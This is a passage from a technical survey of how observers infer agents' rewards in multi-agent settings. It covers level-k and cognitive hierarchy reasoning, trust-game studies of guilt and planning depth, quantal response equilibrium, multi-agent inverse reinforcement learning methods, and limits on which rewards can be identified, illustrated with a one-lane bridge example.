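Even this weaker result is hard to use. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz had difficulty demonstrating the process on a computer because they struggled to find initial beliefs that were both natural and compatible with the truth. They take this as evidence against relying on equilibrium to decide what agents should do in such games, rather than as a flaw in the I-POMDP. The framework only requires each agent to respond as well as it can to what it expects the other to do, which is possible from the first move. It also specifies what an agent should do in situations with several equilibria, such as the bridge.

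The lack of equilibrium in an I-POMDP can even help an observer. Hula and colleagues study social exchange partly to understand psychiatric conditions, so they are interested in the mismatches that keep people from reaching equilibrium. If two people misjudge each other for ten rounds, an observer who assumed equilibrium would attribute their behaviour to their preferences. An I-POMDP at least allows for the possibility that they were wrong about each other.

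## Models with a limited depth of reasoning

An I-POMDP demonstrator considers many possible models of a co-player and revises their probabilities after every observation. Economists who study how people play games have mostly used simpler models. These start with an unsophisticated player, called level 0, who follows a fixed rule, and define each higher level as a response to the levels below it.

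### Building up from a fixed rule

In a level-k model, a level-1 player makes the best response to level-0 play, a level-2 player makes the best response to level-1 play, and so on. Level-0 players usually choose at random. On the one-lane bridge, a level-1 driver therefore thinks the other driver is as likely to go as to wait. Going is worth −3.5 and waiting is worth 0.5, so the level-1 driver waits. A level-2 driver expects the other to wait and therefore goes, while a level-3 driver expects the other to go and therefore waits. Level-0 play gives the chain of "I will go, because you will wait" a starting point, and a driver's level determines how many steps of it they reason through.

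Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) proposed a variant called the cognitive hierarchy in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model*. Each player still believes that they reason more deeply than everyone else, but expects to meet a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^−τ τ^k / k!

Here τ is the average level. *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games*, an earlier version of the work, derives this distribution from the idea that working memory limits each further step of reasoning more than the last. At τ = 1.5, 22 per cent of players are at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2, 13 per cent at level 3, and 7 per cent at higher levels.

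A level-2 driver in this model expects 40 per cent of lower-level drivers to choose at random and 60 per cent to wait. The probability *w* that the other driver waits is therefore 0.8, which is just enough to make going worthwhile.

| Driver's level | *w* in level-k | Choice | *w* in the cognitive hierarchy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Wait | 0.5 | Wait |
| 2 | 1 | Go | 0.80 | Go |
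| 3 | 0 | Wait | 0.55 | Wait |
| 4 | 1 | Go | 0.61 | Wait |

In the level-k model, drivers' choices keep alternating between going and waiting as the level increases. In the cognitive hierarchy, every driver from level 3 upwards waits, because the mix of lower-level drivers they expect to meet always contains enough who might go.

An observer who assumes the wrong level can badly misjudge the rewards. Suppose a driver goes, and the observer knows everything except the driver's penalty C for a crash. If the observer assumes level 1, going is worth 1.5 − 0.5C and waiting is worth 0.5, so C must be below 2. If the observer assumes level 2 in the level-k model, the driver is certain that the other will wait, so going makes sense whatever the value of C.

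The level numbers also differ between the two literatures. A level-1 player who responds to random moves makes the same calculation as a level-0 agent in an I-POMDP, which treats other agents' actions as noise. An average level of 1.5, counted from random play, would therefore be closer to 0.5 in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's numbering.

### Quantal level-k

A quantal level-k model replaces the best response with a softmax, and it extends to games with many steps. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, use a version that works like this. A level-k agent first values each action on the assumption that the co-player follows the level-(k − 1) policy:

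Q_k(s, a₁) = Σ_a₂ π_k−1(a₂ | s) [R(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) max_a₁′ Q_k(s′, a₁′)]

The agent then chooses by the usual softmax, so π_k(a₁ | s) is proportional to exp(β Q_k(s, a₁)).

A program starts from a level-0 policy for each agent and repeats these two steps until it reaches the highest level required. Each agent assumes that its co-player has the same β.

The noise at one level affects the choices at the next. On the bridge with β = 1, a level-1 driver goes only 2 per cent of the time, so a level-2 driver expects little risk of a crash and goes 94 per cent of the time. With β = 0.2, a level-1 driver goes 31 per cent of the time. A crash is so bad that a level-2 driver now goes only 43 per cent of the time.

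Unlike an I-POMDP agent, a quantal level-k agent sees the whole physical state and is certain of its co-player's level and rewards. It never revises this belief, even if the co-player repeatedly takes actions that a level-(k − 1) agent would almost never take. Because the agent assumes its co-player follows the fixed policy π_k−1, it faces an ordinary MDP. The model is in effect a stack of MDPs, each of which uses the solution to the one below.

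This makes the model much easier to solve, but it leaves out some behaviour that nested beliefs were meant to explain. A level-2 driver can edge onto the bridge to make a level-1 driver stop, because the car's position is part of the physical state. But the level-2 driver cannot teach, bluff or build a reputation, because the level-1 driver's policy depends only on that state and not on earlier actions.

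### How deeply people reason

Camerer and colleagues found that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fits data from many games, and that averages between 1 and 2 account for the results of nearly 100 games. Their model describes how people play a game once, before they can learn from experience.

People also seem to expect others to differ in how deeply they reason, as in the cognitive hierarchy model. Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017), in *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, asked one group of participants to predict how another group had played. The predictors often expected a few people to follow a naive strategy and others to play the best response to it.

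With practice and feedback, many people go further than one or two steps. Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, studied 553 people who made over 11,000 decisions in variants of rock-paper-scissors. In their model, CHASE, a level-0 player tends to repeat their recent choices. If Sally has been playing paper, a level-1 opponent plays scissors. A level-2 Sally expects this and plays rock. Players in CHASE keep a probability for each opponent level below their own maximum and update these probabilities after every round, whereas players in a level-k model assume their opponent has a particular level. This makes CHASE closer to an I-POMDP.

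Some participants played against programs that stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time, and couldn't tell the programs from human opponents. They scored above chance against all three, but did worse against the higher levels. According to the fitted model, 79 per cent of participants could reason up to level 3, and about 78 per cent found the right level for their opponent. They also took longer over choices that the model attributed to higher levels.

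Buergi and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are high compared with findings in other settings. The figures don't necessarily contradict the average of 1.5, because that average describes the level people use in a new game, while CHASE estimates the highest level they can use after repeated play. An observer should probably expect shallower reasoning from someone after watching them play one round than after watching them play forty.

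The same study tested the level-0 rule, which the critics of nested models call arbitrary. It compared a rule based on how often the opponent had chosen each action with rules based on past rewards. The frequency rule fitted best across the nine datasets, although the evidence was weaker in individual datasets with human opponents. An observer can therefore test a level-0 rule, at least in a game this simple.

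### Inferring drivers' levels and rewards together

Tian and colleagues use quantal level-k to infer the rewards of two drivers, one of whom has to merge into the other's lane. The observer knows neither driver's level. For a given guess at the rewards R, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each level after each observed action:

P(k | a_1, …, a_t, R) ∝ π_k(a_t | s_t, R) × P(k | a_1, …, a_t−1, R)

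All levels start out equally likely, and the method assumes that a driver's level stays the same throughout an encounter.

These probabilities depend on the rewards because each level's policy does. Suppose a driver waits at the bridge, β = 1, and the observer considers levels 0, 1 and 2. The table shows the result for two guesses at the crash penalty.

| Level | P(wait), penalty 10 | P(level), penalty 10 | P(wait), penalty 1 | P(level), penalty 1 |
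|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

Waiting suggests level 1 if drivers mind crashes a lot, but is almost no evidence about the level if they hardly mind. The method therefore alternates between calculating the probability of each level under the current rewards and adjusting the rewards to make the observed behaviour more likely on average over the levels, until the rewards settle.

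Tian and colleagues first tried the method on simulated agents whose rewards and levels they knew. One test used a version of Pac-Man, in which one agent collects dots and a ghost tries to stop it, and the other used two cars on a two-lane road. In each, the method learned from 30 interactions between agents of various levels. The inferred rewards correlated strongly with the true ones and made the observed behaviour almost as likely as the true model did. The method also beat two alternatives, but they treat this comparison as a sanity check because the simulated agents reasoned exactly as the method assumes.

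One of these alternatives puts every driver at level 1. The other assigns the roles of leader and follower in advance and infers each driver's rewards separately. It assumes that each driver already knows the path the other will take and plans the best response to it, so no driver has to predict how another will react.

The main test used recordings of real drivers in a forced merge, with 30 encounters for training and 15 for testing. The researchers used the inferred rewards to regenerate the test encounters and compared the results with what the drivers did.

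| Method | Average distance from the real paths | Correct predictions of who yields |
|---|---|---|
| Levels inferred | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone at level 1 | 17.38 | 73% |
| Leader and follower | 24.02 | 60% |

In one of the test encounters, both drivers accelerated, the merging driver eased off slightly, and then the other driver slowed down and let them in. The model with inferred levels reproduced this. When every driver was assumed to be at level 1, both cars held back until the end of the lane forced the merging driver to move, just as two level-1 drivers would both wait at the bridge. The leader-follower model predicted that the merging driver would give way.

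The methods also produced different estimates of what the drivers wanted. With inferred levels, the merging driver cared about progress, comfort and safety, while the driver with right of way cared mainly about progress and comfort. With everyone assumed to be at level 1, both drivers appeared to care mostly about safety and comfort. The leader-follower method produced two estimates for the driver with right of way, one emphasising safety and the other progress, depending on where the search started. Tian and colleagues find their own result more plausible because drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to others. But nobody knows the real drivers' rewards, so the test can only check the predictions.

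The test also covered only 15 encounters, so the 20-point lead over the level-1 model in predicting who yields amounts to about three encounters. The researchers do not state how they chose the drivers' levels when regenerating the test encounters. If they inferred the levels from those same encounters, their method had an advantage that the level-1 model lacked.

### The trust game

Hula and colleagues studied a ten-round trust game, which gives players time to build and exploit a reputation. In each round, the investor has 20 units of money to send or keep. If the investor sends all 20, the amount triples to 60, and if the trustee returns half, both end the round with 30.

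If both players cared only about money, and knew this about each other, the investor would never send any. The trustee would return nothing in the last round, so the investor would send nothing in that round, and the same reasoning would apply to the ninth round and every earlier round. But real investors send about half their money on average.

The model explains this partly by guilt. A player's reward in each round is

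own payoff − α × max(own payoff − partner's payoff, 0)

where α, the guilt parameter, is 0, 0.4 or 1. Each unit that the trustee returns costs them 1 and narrows the gap between the players by 2. In the last round, a trustee who is ahead should therefore return money only if α is above 0.5. A trustee with α = 0.4 who receives the full 60 gets a reward of 36 from keeping everything and 30 from sharing equally.

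In earlier rounds, the same trustee may return a lot of money to attract further investment. An observer who ignored the investor's reaction would mistake this for a strong sense of fairness. To infer guilt correctly, the observer also has to infer how deeply the trustee reasons about the investor and how many rounds ahead they plan.

The model is an I-POMDP in which each player is uncertain only about the partner's guilt. Players initially consider its three possible values equally likely and learn from the partner's moves. As in a level-k model, they assume the partner is exactly one level below them. They also assume the partner plans as far ahead as they do. Hula and colleagues number the lowest level −1. If we number it 0 instead, the investors they considered are at levels 1 and 3, and the trustees at levels 1 and 2.

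### Planning more than two rounds ahead

Earlier researchers had fitted a similar model, but they calculated the value of every possible future, which limited them to planning two rounds ahead. Even when each player's moves are rounded to five options, one round can go 21 ways, two rounds 441 ways, and seven rounds 1.8 billion ways.

Hula and colleagues avoided this by adapting Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a sample of possible futures. To evaluate a player's next move, the program draws a value for the partner's guilt from the player's current belief. It then simulates the coming rounds as if that value were correct, favouring moves that have gone well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new situation, it uses a simple rule to estimate how the remaining rounds would go. It repeats this thousands of times and averages the results for each next move.

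With 25,000 simulated futures, the probabilities for a player's first move were within about 0.1 of their final values, even for a player who planned nine rounds ahead. The calculation took about two minutes. For two-round planning, the new method with 10,000 simulated futures was 200 times faster than the old one. The researchers used planning horizons of 0, 2 and 7 rounds, because players who planned seven rounds ahead behaved almost identically to those who planned nine.

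Longer planning horizons let the model produce sustained deception. A level-2 trustee with α = 0.4 who plans seven rounds ahead begins by returning more than an equal share. A level-1 investor takes this as a sign of guilt and keeps investing until near the end, while the trustee returns less and less. A level-3 investor who also plans seven rounds ahead stays suspicious and cuts investments soon after the trustee gets greedy. But if that investor plans only two rounds ahead, the level-2 trustee exploits them for almost the entire game. Trustees who plan only two rounds ahead deceive poorly because they start taking too much too early. An observer could therefore mistake a short planning horizon for shallow reasoning.

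Hula and colleagues then fitted the model to 195 real pairs. It assigned an average probability of about 0.31 to the moves players actually made, compared with 0.20 for guessing among the five options. The earlier two-round model had done no better than chance on the trustees, at about 0.21. The new fits suggested that trustees with borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves unstable relationships, felt less guilt than healthy trustees. Investors who played against them seemed to plan less far ahead than investors with anonymous healthy partners.

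### Later studies of patients and adolescents

Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018), in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, examined this model's errors. The model overestimated by about 30 per cent how much people invested when playing against trustees with borderline personality disorder. It also missed sudden breakdowns in trust. In one game, the investor sent nothing in the fourth and seventh rounds, just after the trustee had returned very little. The model had assigned these refusals probabilities of only 0.11 and 0.135.

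The researchers added two traits to the model. Risk aversion multiplies the value of the money an investor keeps, so an investor can invest little without distrusting the trustee. Irritability determines how strongly a player reacts when the partner gives less than expected. An irritated player stops planning, feeling guilt and thinking about the partner's beliefs. This goes beyond the original I-POMDP, in which no agent can directly change how another evaluates rewards.

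With these additions, the average probability the model assigned to players' actual choices rose to 0.43 for investors and 0.47 for trustees. At the two points where the real investor had refused, the simulated investor now refused in 43 and 53 per cent of runs.

The new model gave a more precise account of the patients' difficulty. Some trustees felt no guilt at all, and others did not realise that an investor might become irritated. Either trait can ruin the relationship, because a trustee who feels no guilt exploits the investor deliberately, and one who does not foresee irritation does so accidentally. Sixty per cent of trustees with borderline personality disorder had at least one of these traits, compared with 29 per cent of matched healthy trustees. But the difference in investors' planning horizons found in the 2015 study was no longer significant. Part of what had looked like shorter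 planning may have been irritation or caution.

Studies of young people found that risk aversion mattered more than depth of reasoning. In *Multi-Round Trust Game Quantifies Inter-Individual Differences in Social Exchange* (Hula, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2021), 784 people aged 14 to 25 played as investors against a program that imitated healthy adult trustees. Older participants invested more, which was explained in the model by lower risk aversion. Risk aversion alone explained about half the variation in total investment. Participants' depth of reasoning had no relationship with their age, sex, IQ or socio-economic status.

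*Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust* (Reiter, Hula and colleagues, 2023) followed 570 of these participants for about a year and a half. Risk aversion fell as they got older, and none of the other six parameters changed significantly. Participants who reported more difficult childhoods were more irritable in the game.

In another study, groups with similar investments appeared to reason differently. Luo, Hétu and colleagues (2018), in *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, tested 78 people aged about 40 who had taken part as children in a randomised trial of early education. Those who had received the extra education invested an average of 51 per cent of their money, not significantly more than the control group's 46 per cent. But their average reasoning level, as estimated with the model, was 3.05, compared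 with 3.83 for the controls. Luo and colleagues suggest that the controls thought more about their partner's state of mind, while the early-education group focused on future rounds.

The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.047), and the study had no independent measure of how deeply anyone reasoned. It is also surprising that the group with less education reasoned more deeply, and that levels in the adolescent study were unrelated to IQ. Perhaps the level someone uses in this game depends on strategy rather than ability, or perhaps ten choices are too few to estimate it well.

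### Do free levels explain too much?

Critics can object that a model with adjustable levels will fit any behaviour. At the bridge, a driver who goes could be at level 2 and one who waits could be at level 1, so the observer can explain either choice without learning anything about the driver's rewards. The 2018 trust-game model is especially open to this objection because it has seven parameters, with 28,800 possible combinations for an investor, to explain ten choices.

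Statistical penalties for extra parameters offer only limited protection against overfitting. Hula and colleagues compared their models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), on which lower scores are better. The full model scored 20.05 for investors, against 32.2 for random guessing. But they used a version adjusted for short records, which adds about 0.46 for each parameter. The ordinary version adds 2.3, which would raise the full model's score to 32.9, slightly worse than guessing. A separate likelihood-ratio test supported including irritability (p = 0.006 for investors).

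These comparisons concern the whole model, but Reiter and colleagues measured the contribution of the levels separately. When they let levels vary instead of fixing everyone at level 1, the average BIC improved from 30.50 to 29.74. Adding risk aversion and adjustable choice noise improved it by a further 1.41, and adding two irritability parameters improved it by another 1.77. Levels therefore helped about as much per parameter as the other additions.

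Recovery tests answer part of the objection. If a model could fit anything equally well, researchers could not recover the settings of simulated players from their behaviour. In practice they can recover many, including the drivers' rewards, the trust-game players' guilt and the adolescents' risk aversion. Buergi and colleagues also simulated players from several competing models and checked which model fitted each player best. They rarely confused CHASE players with players from the other models. But simulated players follow their model by construction, so recovery tests cannot show that real people reason this way.

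Predicting new data is a harder test. The model in the merging study passed it, though the doubts about the study's size and how it set the levels still apply. The trust-game studies mostly scored their models on the same choices they had used to fit them. Buergi and colleagues also had evidence from brain scans taken while some participants played. They trained a program to predict from brain activity how much, according to CHASE, a participant had just revised their opinion of the opponent's level. The program's predictions had an average correlation of 0.82 with CHASE's values in participants it had not been trained on, and 0.67 in a new group of 47 people. The program was much worse at identifying which level a participant was using, with 43 per cent accuracy when chance was 33 per cent.

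Even a model that predicts well may be wrong about the reasoning behind a choice. *When Collaboration Falters, Insensitivity to How Our Actions Affect Others* (2025) notes that in some games a simple rule can lead to exactly the same choices as sophisticated reasoning about other minds. One person might tell the truth because they have worked out the consequences of lying in their community, and another because they think lying is wrong. To distinguish the first person's deeper reasoning from the second person's moral preference, an observer needs to see both people in a situation where lying would go undiscovered.

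The assumption that each person has a fixed level is also doubtful. Tian and colleagues noticed that drivers sometimes seemed to compete for the higher level at the start of an encounter. In the trust game, an irritated player drops to the lowest level, and in rock-paper-scissors most people changed level to suit their opponent. An observer should therefore distinguish between the highest level someone can reach and the level they are currently using, and not assume that an estimate made while they interact with one partner will hold for the next.

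## Assuming equilibrium instead of nested beliefs

An observer can avoid modelling anyone's beliefs by assuming that the agents are in an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own policy. The observer then looks for reward functions that would make the recorded behaviour an equilibrium. This is the usual approach in multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards of several interacting agents.

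### How equilibrium ends the regress

At the one-lane bridge, each driver had to predict the other's choice from what the other believed about them. In equilibrium, each agent's policy is a fixed function of the state, and each agent correctly predicts the others' policies. The demonstrator's belief about the co-player therefore matches the co-player's policy π₂, which the observer can estimate by counting the co-player's actions in each state. As with any fixed co-player, the demonstrator then faces an ordinary MDP, which *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) calls the induced MDP. The observer can apply single-agent IRL to each agent's induced MDP in turn.

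An observer who assumes equilibrium therefore gives every driver the same *w*, the rate at which oncoming drivers actually wait. This is about right for a driver who has crossed the bridge thousands of times, but for Mira and Theo it is the mistake that led to the wrong crash penalties.

### Quantal response equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard kind, every agent always plays a best response. A single slip in the recorded behaviour would then rule out the true reward function. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed an equilibrium that allows for mistakes. Players choose better actions more often and assume that other players do the same. With a softmax, the demonstrator's policy satisfies

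π₁(a₁ | s) ∝ exp(β Σ_a₂ π₂(a₂ | s) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂))

where Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) is the value to the demonstrator of the two agents' actions together. The co-player's policy satisfies the same equation with the roles reversed. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a pair of policies that satisfies both equations at once.

In one QRE on the bridge with β = 1, each driver goes 28 per cent of the time. Going is then worth −0.66 and waiting 0.28, and a softmax over these values again gives a 28 per cent probability of going. As β grows, QREs approach Nash equilibria. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extends the definition to games in which players move several times.

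*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that QRE and quantal level-k can share a choice formula and reward functions, and differ only in what each agent expects of the others. A level-2 driver expects the other driver to behave at level 1, whereas a driver in a QRE expects the other driver to follow their actual policy.

### From traffic routing to adversarial learning

Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues introduced the problem in 2010 in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They inferred the reward functions of several agents acting without coordination, then had a central controller coordinate the agents by maximising a weighted sum of those rewards. They tested this on traffic routing. Freihaut and Ramponi note that the method did not cover competition, where the observer needs game theory. In 2014, Lin and colleagues covered competition in zero-sum games, in which one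 player's gain is the other's loss, by assuming that the players were in a Nash equilibrium.

These early methods worked only for small problems or simple forms of reward. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced MA-AIRL, a method for larger problems that uses a new kind of equilibrium. If the agents repeatedly take turns revising their actions, each choosing by a softmax given the others' current actions, the probabilities of the joint actions converge to a stable distribution, which is the equilibrium.

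It can differ greatly from a QRE. On the bridge with β = 1, exactly one driver goes in 98 per cent of encounters, because each driver responds to the other's current choice. In the QRE above, the drivers choose independently, so exactly one goes in only 40 per cent of encounters, and they crash in 8 per cent. An observer should therefore consider whether the agents could see each other's choices or signal their own before deciding which equilibrium to assume.

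The probability of a joint action in Yu and colleagues' equilibrium has no simple formula, so they replace it with a product of terms, each the probability of one agent's action given what the others did. They prove that, with enough data, this product leads to the same reward estimates as the joint probability would.

MA-AIRL then trains two programs for each agent, one to imitate the agent and one to tell the imitations from the recorded actions. The second program's score contains an estimate of the agent's reward and a separate term, γh(s′) − h(s), for the part that behaviour cannot determine, as in single-agent IRL.

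Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on simulated agents trained with known rewards, using 200 recorded episodes. In a game where one agent tries to keep another from a target, the inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for an earlier method designed mainly for imitation. MA-AIRL assumes that the recorded behaviour comes from a single equilibrium, and it has to train its imitators by having them interact with the environment.

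Researchers who study animals usually have only recordings. Zhang and colleagues' method learns from these alone, assuming that each agent expects the others to behave as they did in the recordings. They applied it to five pairs of mice that received a reward only when both went to the same zone. In each pair, one mouse tended to lead and the other to follow. The leader's inferred reward depended mainly on its own location, while the follower's depended more on being close to its partner (p = 0.026).

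However, the follower may not have valued company for its own sake. The mice had to be in the same zone to get their reward, and the model could not fully express this rule because it represented each mouse's reward as a sum of separate terms for its own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. Some of the follower's apparent liking for its partner may therefore be a liking for the reward.

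### Which rewards the observer can recover

Even if the agents are in equilibrium, many reward functions could explain their behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi call the set of these functions the feasible reward set and illustrate it with a stag hunt. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. They get 3 each if both hunt the stag, 1 each if both hunt hares, and nothing if they choose differently.

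Suppose an observer sees both hunters choose the stag every time and assumes a Nash equilibrium. The observer can conclude that each hunter does at least as well with the stag as with the hare when the partner hunts the stag. The rewards when the partner hunts a hare could be anything, so the feasible set includes a game in which the stag is always the better choice. An observer who picked that game would expect a hunter to keep hunting the stag after the partner switched to hares, but the hunter would switch too.

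A QRE is more informative because every action sometimes occurs. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, the first hunter has β = 0.5 and chooses the stag 78 per cent of the time, while the second has β = 1 and chooses it 89 per cent of the time. If the observer knows both values of β and that the hunters have the same payoffs, each hunter's choices provide one equation. Solving the two equations correctly shows that the stag is worth about 3 more than the hare when the partner hunts the stag, and about 1 less when the partner hunts a hare. The observer can find both values only because the hunters are unequally noisy. If they had the same β and chose the stag equally often, the two equations would be identical.

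In general, the observer can recover only an average. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the demonstrator's policy depends on

Σ_a₂ π₂(a₂ | s) R(s, a₁, a₂)

which is the reward for action a₁ averaged over what the co-player does. Suppose both drivers go 28 per cent of the time and the observer knows neither the reward for a clear crossing nor the crash penalty. A driver with the true values, 3 and 10, goes exactly as often as one with values of 6 and 17.7. If oncoming drivers became more careful and went only 10 per cent of the time, the first driver would go at 83 per cent of crossings and the second at 97 per cent.

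Freihaut and Ramponi find that a zero-sum game's rewards can be identified up to a constant if each reward is a sum of two parts, one for each player's action. This strong condition rules out any penalty that applies only when both drivers go, including the penalty for a crash.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition for zero-sum games in a QRE with known β. It assumes that the payoff is a weighted sum of *d* known features, and the observer has to find the weights. If one player has *m* actions and the other *n*, comparing how often each player chooses each action yields *m* + *n* − 2 linear equations. The weights are unique if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank *d*, meaning that *d* of the equations are independent.

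Rock-paper-scissors has nine possible outcomes but gives the observer only four equations, which are too few to recover an arbitrary set of payoffs. The observer may not be able to recover even a single unknown. Suppose the observer knows the rules but not how much money is at stake. In the QRE, both players choose each move a third of the time whether they are playing for a penny or a thousand pounds, so the equations have rank zero and the observer learns nothing about the stakes. If winning with rock paid double, the players would no longer choose the moves equally often, and the observer could work out the stakes.

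When the rank is too low, Liao and colleagues' method returns a set of possible rewards instead of a single estimate. The error in this set shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. In games with several steps, the rank condition must hold at the current step and every later one, and their main guarantee requires the players to visit every state reasonably often.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) also infers β. This requires fixing the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged. The method also requires players to choose some actions more often than others. If they choose all actions equally often, the observer cannot tell whether they are choosing at random or value every action equally.

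### Value gap and regret gap

An observer who reproduces everything the agents did may still be wrong about what the others would do if one agent behaved differently. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study this problem for a mediator, such as a navigation app, that recommends an action to each agent. A new app learns from recordings of an expert app's recommendations. The value gap is the most any agent would lose if everyone switched from following the expert app's advice to following the new app's. An app's regret is the most any agent could gain by ignoring its advice while everyone else followed it. The regret gap is the new app's regret minus the expert's.

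For example, an expert app coordinates two drivers for 100 days. Each keeps to their own road and earns 0.5 a day. If the first driver took the second driver's road, the expert app would redirect traffic so that the first driver earned nothing from then on. Nobody tries this, so the recordings don't show how the expert app would respond. A new app copies every recorded recommendation, but would respond to the same move by clearing the road for the first driver, who would then earn 1 a day. The value gap is zero because drivers who follow either app earn the same, but the first driver could gain about 50 by ignoring the new app's advice. Over 1,000 days, the gain would be about 500.

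Tang and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the new policy visits every state and takes every action exactly as often as the expert's. The regret gap can grow in proportion to the length of the interaction. As with tit-for-tat, the recordings do not show how others would respond to a deviation.

Inferring rewards does not by itself solve the problem. In single-agent settings, IRL has better guarantees than copying actions because the learner can practise and correct its errors. Tang and colleagues show that this advantage disappears when performance is measured by the regret gap, because practice doesn't reveal what the expert would have done in states the expert never reached.

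They propose two algorithms as remedies but have not implemented either. MALICE requires recordings in which the expert visits every state at least occasionally, and it gives more weight to the states that deviations would lead to. BLADES requires asking the expert what it would recommend after each possible deviation. An observer studying people could similarly ask them what they would do if a partner behaved differently, or arrange for a partner to do so.

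### Comparing interactive, multi-agent and single-agent IRL

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, tested the case where the observer is also the co-player. Their method, BISIRL, repeatedly finds the rewards that best explain the demonstrator's behaviour in recent encounters, then adjusts its model of the observer's own rewards so that the policies computed for both agents earn the observer more.

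They compared it with three other kinds of IRL in four simulated environments. The table shows the observer's average total reward. The first column is a reference in which both agents know their true rewards, and a good method should come close to it.

| Environment | Reference | Multi-agent IRL | BISIRL | Cooperative IRL | Single-agent IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving an adversary | 5.03 | 5.12 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
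| StarCraft | 19.01 | 18.89 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
| Robot navigating near a human | −20.22 | −20.63 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Computer security | −16.96 | −17.08 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

BISIRL came within 5 per cent of the reference in every environment. Single-agent IRL did worst in robot navigation, where the observer's losses were five times the reference. Cooperative IRL, which assumes that both agents have the same rewards, matched the reference only in StarCraft, where that assumption is true.

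The score of 13.09 for single-agent IRL in the deception game indicates failure. Mao and colleagues computed both agents' policies from the inferred rewards, so the observer played against an inferred adversary. That adversary scored −22.19, compared with −18.91 in the reference, and was therefore easier to deceive than the real one.

Multi-agent IRL had recordings of both agents acting on their true rewards, but BISIRL did not. Single-agent IRL learned from recordings made while the observer was still acting on its initial guess at its own rewards, so the demonstrator was responding to a different partner from the one in the test. Its poor results may therefore come from the outdated recordings as well as from the single-agent model. The comparison also measures how much reward the agents earned, which is only indirect evidence that the inferred rewards were correct.

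### Objections and replies

Many games have several equilibria, and the observer may not know which one the agents are in. Adding noise, which defenders of the equilibrium assumption propose as a remedy, does not always remove this ambiguity. Freihaut and Ramponi use entropy regularisation, which rewards agents for choosing less predictably and leads to a QRE, and they treat the resulting equilibrium as unique. It is unique in zero-sum games, but with β = 1 the bridge has two more QREs, in which one driver goes 95 per cent of the time and the other almost never. The bridge has a single equilibrium only when β is below about 0.3, and drivers that noisy would crash in about one encounter in eight.

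Defenders can better reply that the observer often doesn't need to know which equilibria are possible, because the observer can estimate both policies from the recordings and find rewards that make each a sensible response to the other. This works if all the recordings come from one equilibrium. But suppose northbound drivers have priority in the morning and southbound drivers in the afternoon. An observer who pooled the recordings would see drivers from each side go 48 per cent of the time and infer a crash penalty of 2.5 when it is really 10.

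Zhang and colleagues tested several methods on a mixture of this kind. In their game, two agents can collect separate gems worth 1 each or cooperate to collect one worth 6. Half the recordings showed cooperation and half showed competition. MA-AIRL learned only to compete and earned an average of 0.52, compared with 3.58 for the agents in the recordings. Zhang and colleagues' method learned both behaviours and earned 2.95. MA-AIRL may have failed because it assumes a single equilibrium.

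People may also not be in equilibrium, as Tian and colleagues argued for merging drivers. A QRE allows people to choose badly, but it still requires their expectations to be correct on average. Theo's expectations are not, and more noise would not correct them. Defenders can reply that equilibrium needs fewer assumptions about minds. The observer doesn't have to choose a level-0 rule, a maximum level or a prior over beliefs, and can check whether people's expectations are correct by asking them how often others wait. But a QRE can still be too flexible, because it can fit any behaviour in a single game if the observer may choose any distribution for the noise. Restricting the noise to the softmax form makes the model testable.

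If co-players are still adapting, their average behaviour may not match their policy at any particular time. The observer can compare the first and second halves of the recordings to see whether behaviour has changed, but this would miss changes in how co-players would respond to events that never occurred. *DIML* (2026) uses the behaviour of agents who are still learning, but infers the shared rule that turns everyone's actions into payoffs instead of each agent's private rewards.

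Equilibrium methods can also require less computation, because the observer doesn't have to solve one agent's planning problem inside another's. Zhang and colleagues' method works even without the transition function. It saves computation by taking each agent's expectations directly from the recordings. Zhang and colleagues call inferring those expectations together with the rewards an important next step. That would help with drivers like Mira and Theo, but the observer would again have to work out what each driver believes about the other.

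## Inferring whether an agent is helping or hindering another

Some demonstrators have social goals, which are goals defined by another agent's success or failure. The two simplest are helping and hindering. A parent lifting a child towards a shelf wants the child to reach the biscuits, and a goalkeeper wants the striker to miss.

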